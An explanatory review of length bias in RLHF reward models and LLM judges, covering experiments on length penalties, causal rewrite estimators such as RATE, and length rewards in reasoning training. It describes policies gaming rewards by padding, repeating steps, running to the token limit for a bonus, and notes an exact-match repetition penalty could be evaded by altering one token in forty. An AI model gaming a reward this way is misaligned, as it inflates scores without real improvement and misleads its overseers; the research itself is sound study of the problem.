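The results depended on the goal of the comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model for harmlessness on data from the AI company Anthropic. Its scores had a correlation with length of about −0.3, and PPO against it did not lengthen the answers. Refusals are short and seldom harmful, which may explain the negative correlation. In *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), Shen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data together, and its scores for 4,000 answers rose strongly with length. The preference for length seems to come mainly from judgements of helpfulness.

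### Attempts to stop the lengthening

The researchers then intervened at almost every stage of the procedure. The next table gives average lengths and win rates, this time against standard PPO, so 50% means equally good.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100 tokens, 42% | 203 tokens, 42% | 59 tokens, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230 tokens, 50% | 257 tokens, 50% | 94 tokens, 50% |
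| Beta raised to 0.12 | 120 tokens, 45% | 250 tokens, 45% | 97 tokens, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 tokens, 49% | 249 tokens, 46% | 82 tokens, 41% |
| Long outputs left out of training | 127 tokens, 48% | Failed | Failed |
| Length penalty | Failed | Failed | 72 tokens, 44% |
| Preference data balanced by length | Not run | 148 tokens, 57% | 82 tokens, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added to the data | 139 tokens, 49% | 256 tokens, 58% | 112 tokens, 44% |
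| Low-confidence pairs only | 141 tokens, 44% | 244 tokens, 44% | 97 tokens, 50% |

The length penalty added (1 − length/N) × σ to the reward, where N was about the starting model's average length and σ was a running estimate of the rewards' standard deviation. An answer of twice the usual length lost one standard deviation. On WebGPT and Stack, the runs failed to converge, meaning that the reward did not rise during training. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign of how much PPO depended on length. That is plausible on WebGPT, where there was little to gain except through length. But on Stack, half of the gain was independent of length, so the failure there may be due more to this penalty, or to the instability of PPO, than to the reward model.

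None of the changes to the PPO stage brought the answers back to their original length, and all of them ended with lower reward-model scores than standard PPO. But lower scores did not always mean worse answers. Rescaling the rewards (subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation) cut the WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 128. The judge rated the shorter answers about equal to the longer ones, so the extra hundred tokens had raised the reward without any improvement this judge could detect.

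Balancing the data addresses the cause more directly. The researchers discarded preference pairs until, for each difference in length, the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. For example, they kept equal numbers of pairs in which the preferred answer was 20 tokens longer and 20 tokens shorter. On WebGPT this reduced the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13, but it also reduced accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance, so they did not run PPO with that reward model. On RLCD the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, although longer answers no longer won more often in the data. This is hard to explain if a reward model merely copies an imbalance in its training data.

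Stack was the exception. The reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9% and its correlation with length went to about zero, yet the policy trained on it won 57% of its comparisons with standard PPO. Its answers averaged 148 tokens, down from the starting model's 203. Adding mismatched pairs, which treat a good answer to a different question as the worse answer, worked about as well on Stack (58%) without shortening the answers. Preference training could therefore improve answers without lengthening them, at least where the reward model had something other than length to learn. Researchers have since developed more refined ways to remove the influence of length from a reward model.

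### Was the judge counting words too?

All these win rates come from language model judges, which may themselves favour long answers. If they do, the length-only policy did well because the judge also rewards length, and the experiment exposes a flaw in the evaluation more than one in RLHF. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this problem and therefore put more weight on the reward measurements, which do not involve the judge. They also point out that the length-only policy beat the longest of eight samples with shorter answers, which would not have happened if the judge had considered only length.

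This reply rules out the simplest version of the objection, but the judge could still reward both content and length. In that case, an unknown part of both the 56% and the 58% on WebGPT would be due to length. The interventions are more reassuring, because the same judge had no preference between 128 and 230 tokens on WebGPT and preferred 148 tokens to 257 on Stack. If the judge did favor length, either content could outweigh that preference or the preference weakened once answers were moderately long.

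Human judges might not have solved the problem, since OpenAI's contractors also preferred longer summaries. A preference for longer answers need not be a mistake, either. Singhal and colleagues say that answers of the right length are often more informative, and that their results do not establish flaws in the preference judgements. They also warn that their findings may not hold for larger closed models or for richer preference data than the open datasets of 2023.

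### Newer models

Newer preference data still favour length. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open model, examines three public datasets. In one collected from users of the Arena chatbot-comparison site, preferred answers average 1,055 tokens and rejected ones 624. The gap is much smaller in the other two, at 439 against 373 tokens and 79 against 73. Reward models also still learn to favour length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) finds a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model, although the paper describes its training data as having no explicit preference for length. This correlation was calculated across a benchmark's answers, while the 2023 figures were calculated within sets of eight, so they aren't strictly comparable.

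The amount of improvement that remains when length stays the same has changed. The most direct evidence comes from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which trained two Qwen3 models with GRPO against a reward model from 2025, once with the plain reward and once with a reward that shrinks as an answer gets longer relative to its group. The scores below are from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

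| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,139 tokens, 66.6 | 1,171 tokens, 77.2 |
| Plain GRPO | 2,374 tokens, 85.8 | 2,343 tokens, 90.6 |
| GRPO with length control | 1,377 tokens, 85.9 | 1,178 tokens, 92.8 |

Plain GRPO doubled the length of the answers, consistent with the work from 2023. But the larger model gained slightly more with length control, when its answers grew by only 7 tokens. A judge biased toward longer answers would have favoured the plain version, so such a bias cannot explain this result. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of open-ended requests, plain GRPO nearly tripled the length of the smaller model's answers and lowered its score from 40.1 to 33.9, while the length-controlled version raised it to 44.1. The improvement in these runs did not depend on the extra length, which was a by-product of the training.

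Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward model in *Where and What to Reward* but did nothing to restrain length. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO on 5,000 chat prompts and no KL penalty. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, an estimate of how often it would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's, rose from 4.3% to 61.2%. The uncorrected win rate after training was 68.8%, so the correction removed less than 8 points. On Arena-Hard, a correction for length and formatting lowered the trained model's win rate from 79.4% to 77.0%. The median AlpacaEval answer grew only from 668 to 729 tokens during training.

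That rise overstates the benefit of preference training, because the starting point was a raw pretrained model. A quarter of its answers on Arena-Hard ran until they hit the 4,096-token limit, so much of the gain must have come from learning to answer and stop. A fairer comparison with the 2023 experiments is the run that Yin and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 20.8% to 35.1%. The level of all these figures also depends on the judge. When a Gemini model replaced the original judge, the trained Qwen model's score fell from 61.2% to 21.9%, though it stayed well ahead of models trained only on questions with checkable answers.

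Yin and colleagues also report a result that does not depend on a judge of style. Training the Qwen model on chat prompts, using a reward model with no access to an answer key, raised its accuracy on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems from 71.6% to 79.2%. Training on mathematics with a correctness check raised it to 79.8%. In every run, the median solution length stayed close to the starting model's 466 tokens. A reward model that mostly measured length would be unlikely to produce this gain without longer solutions, and Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may encode some aspects of correct reasoning.

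None of these studies repeats the length-only reward on a current model, so they don't show how much that reward alone would improve one. They also don't isolate why their results differ from those of 2023. Better reward models are a likely reason, since even in 2023 the one dataset with plenty to learn besides length gave results much like those of the new experiments. But the starting models, prompts and judges have also changed.

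Developers still treat growth in length as something to control. *Rufus-Air* applies a length penalty in its final preference stage, which raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 83% to 89%, and on its creative-writing prompts from 39% to 53%. Part of the growth that the penalty was meant to counter came from fine-tuning on examples and training on checkable outcomes rather than from preference training. NVIDIA distinguishes the growth of unscored reasoning in *Nemotron 3 Nano* from reward hacking. The Qwen experiments on chat quality were run with such reasoning switched off, so their estimates apply to models that answer directly.

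## Do raters and reward models favour length itself or what comes with it?

The reward models of 2023 usually gave longer answers higher scores, but longer answers usually also contain more information. A scorer has a length bias only if it would give the same content a higher score for being longer. A third answer to the road-salt question shows the difference. The first two were an 80-word explanation and a 240-word version that only repeats it. The third also has 240 words, but the extra 160 add new facts, such as that even very salty water freezes at about −21 °C and that calcium chloride works in colder weather.

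Three imaginary reward models might score these answers as follows:

| What the model rewards | Short | Padded | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facts only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Facts, with a penalty for padding | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

All three models score the answer with new facts 0.4 points higher than the short one. If a dataset contained only those two kinds of answer, scores would rise equally with length under every model, so we could not distinguish the models by correlating score with length. We can distinguish them by including the padded answer. Its score minus the short answer's is the effect of length, which is 0.4, 0 and −0.2 for the three models. The padded answer and the answer with new facts are both 240 words long, so the difference between their scores is the effect of the facts, which is 0, 0.4 and 0.6.

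Ordinary preference data rarely include both a short answer and a padded version of it. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, describe natural answers as lying on a surface along which content and length change together. A longer answer in the data therefore almost always has different content too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, define the effect of length in causal terms. For a prompt X, let Y(1) be a long version of an answer and Y(0) a short version that is identical in every other respect. If R is the reward model's score, then

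effect of length = average of [R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

The naive alternative is to subtract the average score of the short answers in a dataset from that of the long ones. The two calculations agree when long and short answers differ, on average, only in length. Reber and colleagues also estimate the effect separately for originally short and originally long answers, because lengthening a short answer may affect the score more or less than shortening a long one.

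### Rewriting an answer twice

Measuring the effect of length alone requires two versions of an answer that differ only in length, but real answers come in only one version. Reber and colleagues therefore used OpenAI's GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter, with instructions to change nothing else. It still made other changes. When it shortened film reviews, it also removed stray web-formatting tags, and its rewrites were generally tidier and a little more formal than the originals. If a reward model scores tidier text higher, comparing an original with its rewrite will mix the effect of tidiness with the effect of length.

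RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators, gets around this by rewriting every answer twice. If the original is short, the procedure is:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the original to make it longer.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the longer version to make it short again.
3. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the difference is the estimated effect for that answer.

If the original is long, GPT-4o shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version. Whether the original is long or short, the calculation subtracts the shorter rewrite's score from the longer rewrite's and averages the differences over all the answers, without using the original's score.

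Suppose a hastily typed 80-word answer about road salt scores 1.0, GPT-4o's longer rewrite scores 1.5, and GPT-4o's shortened version of that rewrite scores 1.4. Comparing the two rewrites puts the effect of length at 0.1, since both have been tidied. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite would put it at 0.5, because that also counts the 0.4 that came from tidying.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The first is that the score is a sum of two parts, where length affects only one part and the features that the rewriter changes by accident affect only the other. The second is that these accidental changes follow the same distribution whether the rewriter lengthens or shortens the text.

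The correction can be large. The paper lists eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' explanations for lay readers, with scores from ArmoRM, an open reward model. The scores range from about 0.08 to 0.17. When we compare each original with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by an average of 0.019. When we compare the two rewrites, the longer one scores higher five times out of eight, by an average of 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but they illustrate how much of an apparent length effect can come from the rewriter.

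### Was earlier length bias overstated?

Reber and colleagues measured how length affects the scores that three open reward models, FsfairX, OffsetBias and ArmoRM, give to ELI5 answers and IMDB film reviews. For FsfairX, the naive comparison gave a larger length effect than RATE did, and they conclude that the model's length bias may have been overreported. OffsetBias was an attempt to correct FsfairX's biases. By RATE's estimate, it removed the remaining preference for length but introduced a penalty for complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and no penalty for complexity.

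One test of RATE used a classifier that rates how positive a film review is, a score that length should hardly affect. The test used samples of about 9,000 reviews and varied the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100%. As this share rose, the naive estimate of length's effect grew, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. This is good evidence that RATE removes correlations that exist only in the data. It is weaker evidence that the rewrites change nothing but length, because a sentiment classifier's score would not change if GPT-4o also added facts.

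*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares answers without holding their content fixed. Ten reward models, including FsfairX, scored concise, ordinary and detailed answers by GPT-4. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest. FsfairX's average scores were 2.7 for detailed answers, 1.8 for ordinary ones and −1.4 for concise ones. Hu and colleagues present this as length bias, but they had asked for detailed answers that covered every relevant aspect. The comparison therefore resembles the one between the short road-salt answer and the one with new facts, and all three imaginary reward models would produce the same ordering.

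### What counts as changing only the length?

RATE's second assumption is hard to satisfy when the attribute is length, because a rewriter has to add something to lengthen an answer and leave something out to shorten it. If GPT-4o adds facts when lengthening an answer and drops facts when shortening one, these changes do not cancel, and RATE's estimate of the effect of length includes the value of the facts.

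One of the printed ELI5 examples shows this partly happening. The original lists advantages of solid-state drives, and the first item is only that smaller sizes are available. After GPT-4o lengthened the list and then shortened it again, the item also included the facts that the drives are smaller than hard disks and suit compact devices. If the longer version contained this addition too, it cancels out when the two rewrites are compared, but any fact that GPT-4o added and then removed does not.

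Reber and colleagues accept that the wording of the instruction partly defines what is measured, and they advise researchers to read the rewrites and revise the instruction. Kim and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which two answers have the same content only if they convey the same meaning, though tone, redundancy and structure may differ. By this standard, the padded road-salt answer is a longer version of the short one, but the answer with new facts is not.

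In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied the double rewrite to newer reward models. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o write a longer and a shorter version of each answer. Four open reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while the majority of human judges preferred it only 33.7% of the time. This is consistent with Reber and colleagues, who argued that naive comparisons exaggerate length bias, not that the bias is absent. The preference rate also doesn't measure how much higher the longer version scored, since a reward model that always scored it slightly higher would reach 100%.

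However, the 60.1% does not isolate a preference for padding. In the paper's illustration, the short answer states that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer one also mentions jogging and cycling, gives a minimum of 30 minutes a day and names the stress hormone cortisol. Its language is stiffer too, with phrases such as "muscular fortification". The reward models may have been scoring the new details, the technical vocabulary or the length.

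Mathematics problems allow tighter control, because researchers can check that a longer solution is still correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected three solutions to each of a set of school mathematics questions: a correct one (171 words on average), a wrong one (184) and a wordier correct one (477). They measured how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the wrong one. Making the correct solution wordier should not change this rate.

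It changed for all five models, but not in the same direction. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance at picking ordinary correct solutions over wrong answers, but usually picked the correct ones when they were wordy. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this can overcorrect. A reward model can reasonably score a padded correct solution below a concise one, but it should still score it above a wrong answer.

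### What people prefer

Hu and colleagues had 25 people who worked with language models compare answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's ordinary answers. Concise answers won 10.8% of the time and detailed ones 61.6%. Detailed answers still won 56.0% of the time against reference answers of similar length, so their advantage did not come entirely from being longer.

These results fit those of Bharadwaj and colleagues if people value additional information but not additional words. When GPT-4o was told to lengthen an answer and change nothing else, about two-thirds of the majority votes went to the shorter version. At least some of the longer answers contained new details, but those details may have been unnecessary or the prose may have been clumsy.

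However, the agreement rate that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three judges of a pair agreed only about one time in six. The judges had also passed a screening test and had to justify each choice in writing, so they may have read more carefully than annotators who work quickly through many comparisons. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which annotators often preferred longer answers even when the content was the same. A dataset can therefore contain a real human preference for padding, but the newer evidence gives little reason to assume that every dataset does.

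### What model judges prefer

Hu and colleagues propose that an answer's quality has two components, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer. They measure it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much unpredictable content the answer adds given the question.

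One test used GPT-4 as the judge. Answers pasted three times, which tripled their length without adding information, lost to the originals more often than they won. So did answers filled with broad, unrelated details and matched to the originals in entropy. Detailed answers won 65.8% of the time and concise ones 16.0%, close to the human figures. These results rule out a judge that simply counts words, but not one biased towards skilful padding, because repetition and irrelevant digressions are obvious faults.

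GPT-4's preference for longer answers also had a limit. When the researchers asked for answers in different length ranges, the win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words, even though entropy kept rising. Hu and colleagues suggest that the longest answers became less consistent or otherwise less desirable. Alternatively, the additional information may no longer have been useful, since entropy does not measure whether a fact is relevant or true.

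In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) directly tested whether model judges favour fluent padding. In 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but was written to add no facts, so an unbiased judge should call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was 0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4.

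Soumik concludes that Claude prefers concise answers. But with 50 pairs, the standard error can be as large as 0.14, so neither Claude's result nor GPT-4o's is clearly different from zero. Llama's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for padding is much harder to attribute to chance. A Gemini model wrote the padding, so the two Gemini judges may also have been responding to a familiar style.

In 25 further pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length. The longer answer was better in these pairs, and every judge chose it at least 88% of the time. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro thus favoured longer answers whether or not they added information, while GPT-4o and Claude favoured them consistently only when they did.

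More recent judges may be less biased. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a verbosity bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the MT-Bench benchmark. Its measure differs from Soumik's, so the numbers are not comparable. The paper also warns that the result may not hold for other tasks or scoring instructions.

Longer summaries of news articles still win much more often when other differences aren't controlled for. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four language models summarised 200 science articles and four models judged the results. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, though the average difference was 13 or 14 words. After the models revised their summaries to about a tenth of each article's length, the average difference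 fell to about one word and the longer summary won 57%.

Zarei and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the removal of verbosity. They may be right, but a shortened summary may also lose facts, and the study has no human judgements to check the verdicts against. A single extra word is unlikely to sway a judge often enough to explain the remaining 57%, so much of it probably comes from something that accompanies the small differences in length, such as which model wrote the summary.

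*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) tested whether length caused two Gemma judges, both Google models, to score the same text differently. Length was one of the strongest predictors of the difference between their scores. The researchers took the 24 texts with the most unusual differences and had an editor model shorten them to a median of 69% of their original length while keeping every technical claim. The score difference changed by only 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.15 to 0.21). Length therefore seems not to have caused the disagreement, although both judges could still favour longer texts by the same amount.

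### When is length part of quality?

Extra length improves a response when it adds something the reader needs, such as a missing step in a set of instructions, the reasoning behind a result, or a warning that tonight will be too cold for salt to melt ice. A correction that removed all association between length and score would therefore make a scorer worse.

New information is not always useful, however. In an example from Hu and colleagues, the question was only whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 as judge chose an answer that spent hundreds of words on context and the nuances of language, while human judges chose a shorter one. Likewise, the freezing point of calcium chloride may be of no use to someone who wants to know why salt melts ice, but someone who has to treat a road tonight might need it. The right length depends on the question and the person asking, which a fixed number of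 points per word cannot capture.

Length becomes a shortcut when words that add nothing for the reader still raise the score. A policy can always repeat itself, even when it has no more relevant facts to add. Suppose a reward model gives 0.4 points for the new facts about road salt and 0.1 for padding. A policy that can supply the facts will earn more by including them, but one that can't will still earn 0.1 by padding. It could also invent facts, and a reward model that cannot check them might give it 0.4.

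## How are rewards for length built, and how do models game them?

Developers who reward length on purpose usually want longer reasoning. DeepSeek's first reasoning model wrote longer solutions as it improved, but rewarding length directly doesn't necessarily improve reasoning, because a program that counts tokens gives a repeated step the same credit as a new one. A length reward therefore needs some further restriction. Researchers added most of the restrictions described here after a looser version had failed.

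### A bonus for every token

Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, tried the simplest design, which adds a length bonus to a score for correctness:

reward = L/Lmax + correctness

L is the answer's length in tokens, Lmax is the context limit, and correctness is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Chen and colleagues worried that ordinary training would teach models to write too little, because correct solutions tend to be short. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs averaged 3,792 tokens on the math problems it got right and 10,485 on those it got wrong.

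Under this formula, no wrong answer can outscore a right one, because the bonus is at most 1 and the gap between right and wrong is 2. But a model that is unsure of the answer can still gain by never giving one. Suppose its solutions to a problem take up a quarter of the length limit and are right with probability p. Its average reward is then 2p − 0.75. If it instead writes until the limit cuts it off, it is marked wrong for giving no answer but gets the full bonus, so its reward is −1 + 1 = 0. Running to the limit therefore earns more whenever p is below 37.5%.

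This bonus lengthened answers more than any other method Chen and colleagues tried. Accuracy fell, and the model finished a smaller share of its answers within the limit. The researchers concluded that length results from better reasoning rather than causing it.

Their other methods included training only on questions where the correct answers were longer than the wrong ones, and leaving unfinished answers out of training. These also lengthened answers and hurt accuracy. The one exception was a reward for words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", up to 20 per answer. A model can inflate a keyword count as easily as a token count, so the cap may have mattered more than the words, because keywords after the twentieth earned no further reward.

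Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, reproduced the linear bonus with a limit of 3,072 tokens. By step 54 the limit was cutting off 52.9% of outputs, and accuracy had dropped severely. A higher limit would probably have delayed this, but the formula rewards the fraction of the limit used, so the model would still have an incentive to reach it.

### Length and format without an answer key

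Xin and colleagues then designed a reward that needs no answer key. A program checks whether the solution ends with a boxed answer and whether the box contains valid mathematics. An empty box fails, and so does "x +* 2". The format reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. With x = L/Lmax, the length reward rises to a peak at half the maximum length and then falls:

- up to half the maximum: 1 − (1 − 2x)²
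- beyond half the maximum: 1 − 2(2x − 1)²

If the format is right, the total is the sum of the two rewards. If it is wrong, the total cannot exceed zero, so a model gets no reward for length without a valid box but can still lose points for writing too much.

| Share of maximum length | Length reward | Total, right format | Total, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
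| 50% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100% | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The length reward does not depend on whether the answer is correct. If the correct answer is 12, a solution that ends with a boxed 7 gets the same reward as an equally long one that ends with a boxed 12.

Xin and colleagues trained six models with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems and tested them on competition problems from AIME 2024, MATH500 and AMC 2023. The table gives the average accuracy across the three sets.

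| Model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (OctoThinker) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

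The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 56.8 when trained without the answer key and 53.0 when trained with it. This lead is fragile because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but counts for a third of the average, and solving two more of them accounts for 2.2 of the 3.8 points. When the researchers trained on a different set of problems, the lead was about 3.6 points, but all of it came from solving four more AIME problems. The two models tied on MATH500, and the one trained without answers did worse on AMC.

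Another comparison in the paper supports the same conclusion. The researchers replaced the smooth curve with straight lines through the same three points (0 at zero length, 1 at the halfway mark and −1 at the maximum). The average fell to 51.0, slightly below the result for format alone. They suggest that the exact shape matters little, since 51.0 is close to the correctness baseline. But two nearly identical rewards gave results 5.8 points apart, so a lead of 3.8 points may be mostly chance.

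Most of the improvement on the Qwen model came from format. Rewarding format alone raised its average from 36.6 to 51.6, and about 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 training steps. The starting model could evidently solve many problems but often failed to present an answer the checker would accept. Fine-tuning the model on its own correctly formatted answers fixed this without reinforcement learning, giving 71.3% on MATH500, compared with 70.1% for the format reward.

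Adding the length reward to the format reward raised the score by 5.2 points on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.1 on the largest one. The best evidence that the length reward helps comes from Llama and Mathstral on MATH500, a test set large enough for such differences to be meaningful. Accuracy there rose from 59.0% with the format reward alone to 64.6% on Llama, and from 52.0% to 62.8% on Mathstral. Penalising both very short and very long answers may stop a model from skipping steps or running out of tokens before it gives its boxed answer. Llama's overall average was still lower than when it was trained with the answer key, at 35.7 compared with 38.7.

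The reward has to peak somewhere in the middle of the length range. Peaks at 40%, 60% and 80% of the maximum length gave average scores between 55.4 and 57.4 on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the peak was at the maximum, answers quickly grew to the limit, as they had with the linear bonus. When it was at 10%, answers kept shrinking, and accuracy declined after an early rise.

Xin and colleagues argue that these rewards only make a model use mathematical ability it already has. Their evidence is pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 sampled answers is right. On MATH500, it was 94.0% before training and 94.4% after training with either the correctness reward or the format-length reward. On AMC, it stayed at 92.8% with the format-length reward and fell to 90.4% with the correctness reward.

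These scores fit the argument, but they had little room to rise. AIME scores had more room, and there the correctness reward raised pass@64 from 63.3% to 73.3%, while the format-length reward raised it to 66.7%. Those gains amount to three problems and one problem, too few to settle whether a model can learn something from a correctness reward that it can't learn from a reward for format and length.

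This design did not entirely prevent padding. On a problem about two dog walkers, the trained model kept writing that it would solve the problem step by step again, then repeated the same equations. Such repetition didn't become more common during training, at least by the researchers' measure, the longest stretch of text that an answer repeats exactly.

### Would a random reward have worked as well?

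The Qwen results also need careful interpretation because these models can improve under a reward that contains no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards reflected the correct answers.

Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, which GRPO shares with PPO. Clipping limits the ratio by which an update can change a token's probability, so likely tokens can gain more than unlikely ones. If the limit allows an increase of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Clipping can therefore strengthen habits that the model already has, even when the reward is noise. Qwen2.5-Math had a useful habit of reasoning by writing code without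 running it, and the share of its answers that did so rose from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from the same rewards.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy rewards, describes two alternatives. The first is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The second is that strong models improve under random rewards regardless of model family, and that the clipping bias is too small to matter. The review leaves the question open, but notes that the gains largely vanish on AIME 2025, a newer test.

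*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes random rewards with clipping as mainly changing the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens, sometimes preceded by an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Results differed sharply with and without the instruction, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. An instruction can therefore bring out useful behaviour that random updates then happen to reinforce.

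Clipping does not explain the results of Xin and colleagues, because the Qwen model still averaged 55.0 without it. Contamination explains at most part of the gains, because on three test sets that they consider clean, the format-length reward raised the average from 5.2 to 18.8, and the correctness reward raised it to 16.3. But they did not run a random reward in their own set-up, so we can't tell how much of the Qwen gain any reward, even a random one, would have produced.

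Comparing a format reward alone with a format and length reward partly avoids this problem, because both runs should benefit about equally from anything unrelated to the reward. In that comparison, length adds a few points on most of the models. This is a much weaker claim than saying that length and format can replace an answer key.

### Shorter when right, longer when wrong

If an answer key is available, the reward for length can depend on whether the answer is right. Yeo and colleagues did this after a plain correctness reward had made two models write past a 16,000-token window, which lowered their accuracy. Their cosine reward favours short solutions among the correct ones and long solutions among the wrong ones, to encourage the model to think longer about problems it cannot yet solve.

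The reward moves along a cosine curve from a starting value at zero length to an end value at the limit:

reward = end value + ½ × (starting value − end value) × (1 + cos(πx))

In one set-up, the reward for a correct answer fell from 2 to 1 as the answer got longer, while the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0. An answer that hit the length limit got −10.

| Share of limit used | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
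|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% | 1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% | 1.15 | −1.46 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 |

With these values, length and accuracy were more stable during training than with the plain correctness reward, and the trained model also did better on other benchmarks. The large penalty at the limit removes the incentive that made the linear bonus fail.

But the reward for longer wrong answers is much steeper than the reward for shorter correct ones. A model that is right half the time can raise its average reward from −3.3 to −0.2 by stopping at three quarters of the length limit instead of a quarter, without becoming more accurate. At these settings, extra length raises the average reward unless the model is right more than 10 times out of 11 (about 91%).

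With enough training, the model began to pad its reasoning on hard questions, repeating itself instead of learning to solve them. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was exploring fewer approaches. They observed that low accuracy made the padding worse by increasing the pressure towards length, as expected from the arithmetic.

They countered this with a repetition penalty. A program checks for any run of 40 tokens that has already appeared in the answer and subtracts 0.05 points for each token in the repeated run. In the set-up above, with an output limit of 14,336 tokens, a wrong answer gains about 0.001 points for each added token between a quarter and three quarters of the limit. The penalty for an exactly repeated token is therefore about 50 times the reward for the added length. The penalty shortened the reasoning and improved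 results on the benchmarks.

The repetition penalty worked best when it mainly affected tokens near the repetition. Reinforcement learning can multiply a reward by a discount factor for each token between the reward and the token being updated. Discounting only the repetition penalty, by a factor of 0.999 per token, raised the model's score on MATH-500 to 58.0%, from 55.7% with no discount on either reward. Discounting the correctness reward by a factor of 0.99 lowered the score to 47.9%, below the 50.4% the model had before reinforcement learning. At that factor, a token 500 places before the end receives less than 1% of the final reward, and the model learned to abandon approaches too quickly.

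The 40-token rule catches only exact copies. A policy that changed one token in every 40 could repeat a paragraph indefinitely without a penalty.

### Rewarding length only when the answer is correct

Training on some tasks makes models write less. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to make yes-or-no judgements for Netflix, such as whether a user's query breaks the company's guidelines on sensitive content. Human annotators supplied the correct labels. When the reward depended only on the label, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shortened its reasoning from about 300 tokens to 170, and its judgements got worse. The researchers call this reasoning collapse, and they tried three length rewards to prevent it.

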